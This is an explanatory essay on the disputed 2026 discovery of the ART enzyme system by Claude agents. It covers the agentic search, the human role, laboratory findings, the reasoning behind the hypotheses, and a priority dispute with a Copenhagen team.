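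When a group can't test all its hypotheses, having more of them helps little by itself. Sina gives the example of a group that used to have ten ideas a month and could test eight. With AI, it has a hundred and can test ten. If one idea in ten is right and the group picks at random, it will find about one good idea a month, up from 0.8. To do much better, it has to pick well, which neither the experts nor the language models in the earlier studies could reliably do. Nearly half of the surveyed scientists said that AI was pushing them towards incremental questions with plenty of data and clear ways to check the answer. Choosing such questions will raise the success rate, but it leaves hard-to-check questions to others.

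## The disputed discovery of an enzyme family by Claude agents

In 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents search a vast DNA database for unusual enzymes, and on September 23 it announced that they had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses. A biologist in Copenhagen soon replied that his team had already found it. Nobody yet knows what the system does. This case makes it easy to distinguish noticing a pattern, explaining it and being the first to notice it, which accounts of discoveries often treat as one thing.

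A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Jumbo phages are bacteria-infecting viruses with unusually long genomes. CRISPR is a bacterial defence that stores scraps of DNA from past viruses between short repeated sequences. RNA copies of these scraps guide a cutting protein to matching viruses. Biologists adapted CRISPR to edit genes by supplying their own guide RNAs.

The repeated DNA sequences in CRISPR were known for 18 years before anyone proposed the right hypothesis about them. Japanese researchers came across the repeats in 1987 while sequencing a bacterial gene. In 2005, several groups saw that the sequences between the repeats matched viruses and proposed that they were part of an immune system. An experiment confirmed this in 2007.

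### How the agents searched

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a September 2026 preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, starts from a weakness in the usual way of searching DNA databases. Biologists use programs that look for relatives of known systems and sort them by features chosen in advance. These programs can't flag an oddity that nobody thought to list, and human experts, who could notice one, can't examine billions of sequences. The researchers, who all work at Anthropic, wanted to know whether language models that read the data themselves would also notice things nobody had told them to look for.

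Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes the search:

1. People gave Claude one brief, which was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of proteins.
2. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 divided up the work. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went.
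3. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases. In bacteria these enzymes often work with a partner protein whose gene sits close by, so the agents also scored 3,564 families of possible partners.
4. They wrote 19 reports for people to review.

The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, which used an average of about 227,000 tokens each. Anthropic's announcement gives rounder figures of 950 agents, 3,500 candidate systems and 20 reports.

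The discovery came from a side investigation, in which one agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it and an array of evenly spaced repeats that do not code for a protein. An array has 3 to 21 repeats, and each repeating unit is about 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA) long. The layout resembles CRISPR, but ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays.

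### Signals inside the model

Biologists have long had software that finds repeats, but someone has to think of running it on the right stretch of DNA. According to the session transcripts, the agent found these repeats by reading the DNA. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to specific internal signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. These signals are patterns in the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

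What a model writes about its own reasoning is not always accurate, so this evidence makes the transcript more believable. How much more believable depends on the experiment. A signal that rises whenever the text contains repeats could be a by-product of something else. But if the model stops noticing repeats when researchers suppress the signal, its recognition of them depends on that signal.

Either way, the signal can explain only how the agent detected the array. Genomes contain many uninteresting repeats, so to pick this one out, the agent also needed some idea of what normally sits beside a reverse transcriptase. It could have learned that only from its training or from what it read during the search. The dispute over priority depends partly on what that training contained.

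### What people did

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The announcement limits the scientists' part to the first prompt and the laboratory work, but the technical report describes a larger role. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the report divides the project into two phases. The search ran without human intervention, but in the second phase the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

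| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the type of enzyme and the database | People |
| Collecting and ranking candidates | Agents |
| Noticing the repeats | One agent |
| Reviewing the reports | People |
| Analysing ART further | Claude, under people's direction |
| Laboratory experiments | People |
| Working out the function | Nobody yet |

"Autonomous" fairly describes the search, but not the whole study. The choice in the first row also mattered a great deal, because biologists already knew that reverse transcriptases in bacteria include many antiviral defences and useful tools. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who noted that four of the study's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

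### What the laboratory confirmed

Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They also looked at published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. A quarter of an hour into an infection, up to 8% of the phage's RNA came from the array. This was a real test, because the array might have produced no RNA. The phage probably benefits from making so much of these RNAs, though the amount doesn't show how.

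The experiments did not show that the enzyme is active or that it does anything to these RNAs. Constantin reports that Anthropic acknowledges both gaps in its preprint. There is also no evidence that ART edits genes, and Amodei wrote that it was not yet clear whether the system would have any use in biotechnology.

### Pattern, rule and explanation

The claim that ART is a family is inductive, whereas counting the repeats in one stretch of DNA only describes a known sequence. If several phages have this kind of enzyme beside an array and a partner gene, one can infer that the three belong together and expect to find them together in phages that nobody has sequenced yet. New genomes could provide evidence against this inference.

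Yoon and colleagues then suggest that the various RNAs direct the enzyme. This is abduction, because the suggestion would explain why a phage makes so much RNA right beside the gene for an enzyme that uses RNA. It is a full hypothesis, but people were directing the analysis by then, so it may owe as much to them as to Claude.

The hypothesis is testable, and it has rivals. The three in this table are illustrations, not a list from the preprint.

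| Possible role of the RNAs | Does the enzyme copy them into DNA? | Do they match a target elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Templates for the enzyme to copy | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Guides that lead the enzyme to a target | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Decoys that distract the bacterium's defences | No | Not necessarily |

High levels of RNA during infection are consistent with all three possible functions, so the existing evidence can't distinguish between them. A biochemist could begin to do so by mixing the purified enzyme with the RNAs and checking whether any DNA appears. Researchers could also delete the array from a phage and test whether the phage still infects bacteria as well as before.

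Anthropic's own reason for optimism is also inductive. Only a handful of known systems combine these features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. Suppose there are five. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will be like the earlier ones as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is the number of successes in n cases. Five out of five gives 6/7, or about 86%. But the rule assumes that the five are typical of all systems with these features, and they probably aren't. Biologists look hardest at systems that cut and paste DNA, because those are useful, so a system with the same layout and a duller job could easily have escaped attention. As in the number game, the conclusion depends on how the examples were chosen.

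### Whether finding the pattern is the easy part

Some biologists thought the announcement made too much of the result. James O'Donnell's article in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), describes a widely shared post by a biologist who wrote that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London similarly told the press that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

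They are right about where ART stands, which is roughly where CRISPR stood in 1987. The objection is weaker as a criticism of the search, because if odd clusters are easy to find, the hard part is deciding which of them deserve months of laboratory work. The agents reduced 3,564 candidate families to 19 reports, or about one in 190. To learn whether the agents chose well, someone would have to study the other reports as thoroughly as ART, along with a sample of the rejected candidates. If the rejected ones were just as interesting, the ranking would have added nothing.

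O'Donnell's article also discusses a broader complaint that AI companies present their systems as discoverers, whereas critics regard them as tools, like microscopes, in a science that advances through collaboration. The comparison fits some of this project but not the decisive moment. Nobody pointed the agent at the array, and it decided to count the repeats and check whether anyone had described them. Sudre considers this a real change because the agent took a broad instruction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

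Much of the argument is about what "discovery" means. An agent appears to have made a discovery in the sense of noticing something that isn't in the scientific literature, but neither Claude nor anyone else has established what it is and does. Anthropic's comparison with CRISPR encouraged readers to take "discovery" to mean that this had been established, which the evidence didn't support.

### Who noticed it first

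Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, has studied these enzymes with Gao and colleagues. Their paper, *UG/Abi*, had already described a highly diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases with links to defence. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, a co-author of that paper, later read Anthropic's preprint and called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

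Mestre told *The New York Times* that he first found the ART enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had not published its work, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* story, reports that he thinks Anthropic's finding matches his team's work.

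Anthropic's announcement credits earlier studies with identifying the enzyme. The company claims that Claude appears to be the first to notice the array and the partner protein. Priority therefore depends on when Mestre's team saw the repeats, which he puts at more than a year before the announcement, not four years.

Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the *Times* that many people in the field know about "these systems". His comment supports Mestre if he meant the arrays, but adds little if he meant the enzymes. Amodei also acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar to ART in some ways.

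Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what his team had told Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing ART. The last statement is narrower than the original claim because it covers only published work.

By October, Mestre was more cautious. He told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, but that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous" implies. Recul noted on October 16 that outsiders could not compare the two findings because Mestre's work was still unpublished. Anthropic had posted its preprint on bioRxiv five days earlier. In the headline of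 its announcement, last modified on October 28, Anthropic still says that Claude discovered the system.

### What "new" means here

If unpublished work counts, Mestre's account would mean that ART was not new. Claude could still have found it independently, as Adams and Leverrier each did with Neptune. The two sides of the dispute may be using different standards.

| New to | Is ART new? | What could change the answer |
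|---|---|---|
| The published literature | Apparently | An earlier paper describing the array |
| Everyone | No, if Mestre is right | Dated files from his team |
| Claude | Yes, if Anthropic is right | Proof that the model had received the team's work |

Scientists usually give credit to whoever publishes first, partly because others can check a publication. By that custom, Anthropic has a good claim to priority. But the last two rows matter more for judging whether an AI system can go beyond what people have already found. The last row is the easier of the two to settle, because Mestre's team could show an independent expert its dated analyses of the repeats. That would establish when the team noticed them without requiring it to publish everything.

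### What would show that Claude found it independently

Dated files cannot show how Claude arrived at the same pattern. The resemblance between the two findings is some evidence of a leak, but its strength depends on how likely Claude was to find ART without one. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose that you gave the team's work a 5% chance of having entered Claude's training before you saw the result, and that a model trained on it would report ART in 90% of searches.

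| How often a model without that training would report ART | Chance of a leak, given that Claude reported it |
|---|---|
| 30% of searches | 14% |
| 3% of searches | 61% |

Independent discovery is quite plausible. Both groups had access to the DNA and were studying the same class of enzymes, and the pattern is conspicuous to anyone who looks at that stretch. The internal signals also suggest that Mythos 5 can spot repeats without help. But they don't rule out a leak, because a model that had learned about jumbotrons would still use that ability when it read the array.

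Anthropic could measure the figure in the left-hand column by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre's team shared anything about the repeats. If that model found ART, the case for independence would be strong. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model may be less capable. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting artificial arrays beside other enzymes in a copy of the database and measuring how often Mythos 5 reports them, since it could not have learned about those arrays from any conversation.

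An outside auditor could also search the training data for sentences from the team's drafts. The nickname alone would be a poor search term, because a jumbotron is also a giant stadium screen. Finding the sentences would refute Anthropic's denial, but failing to find them would only support it, because the data could contain the same information in other words.

None of these checks would show whether the authors had heard about the arrays from colleagues, which is closer to what Mestre now suspects. To find that out, outsiders would need the exact brief, the complete session transcripts and a record of what people told Claude in the second phase. If the brief mentions only new reverse transcriptases, and the transcripts show the agent coming across the array on its own, then human direction can explain why Claude searched among these enzymes but not why it singled out this one.
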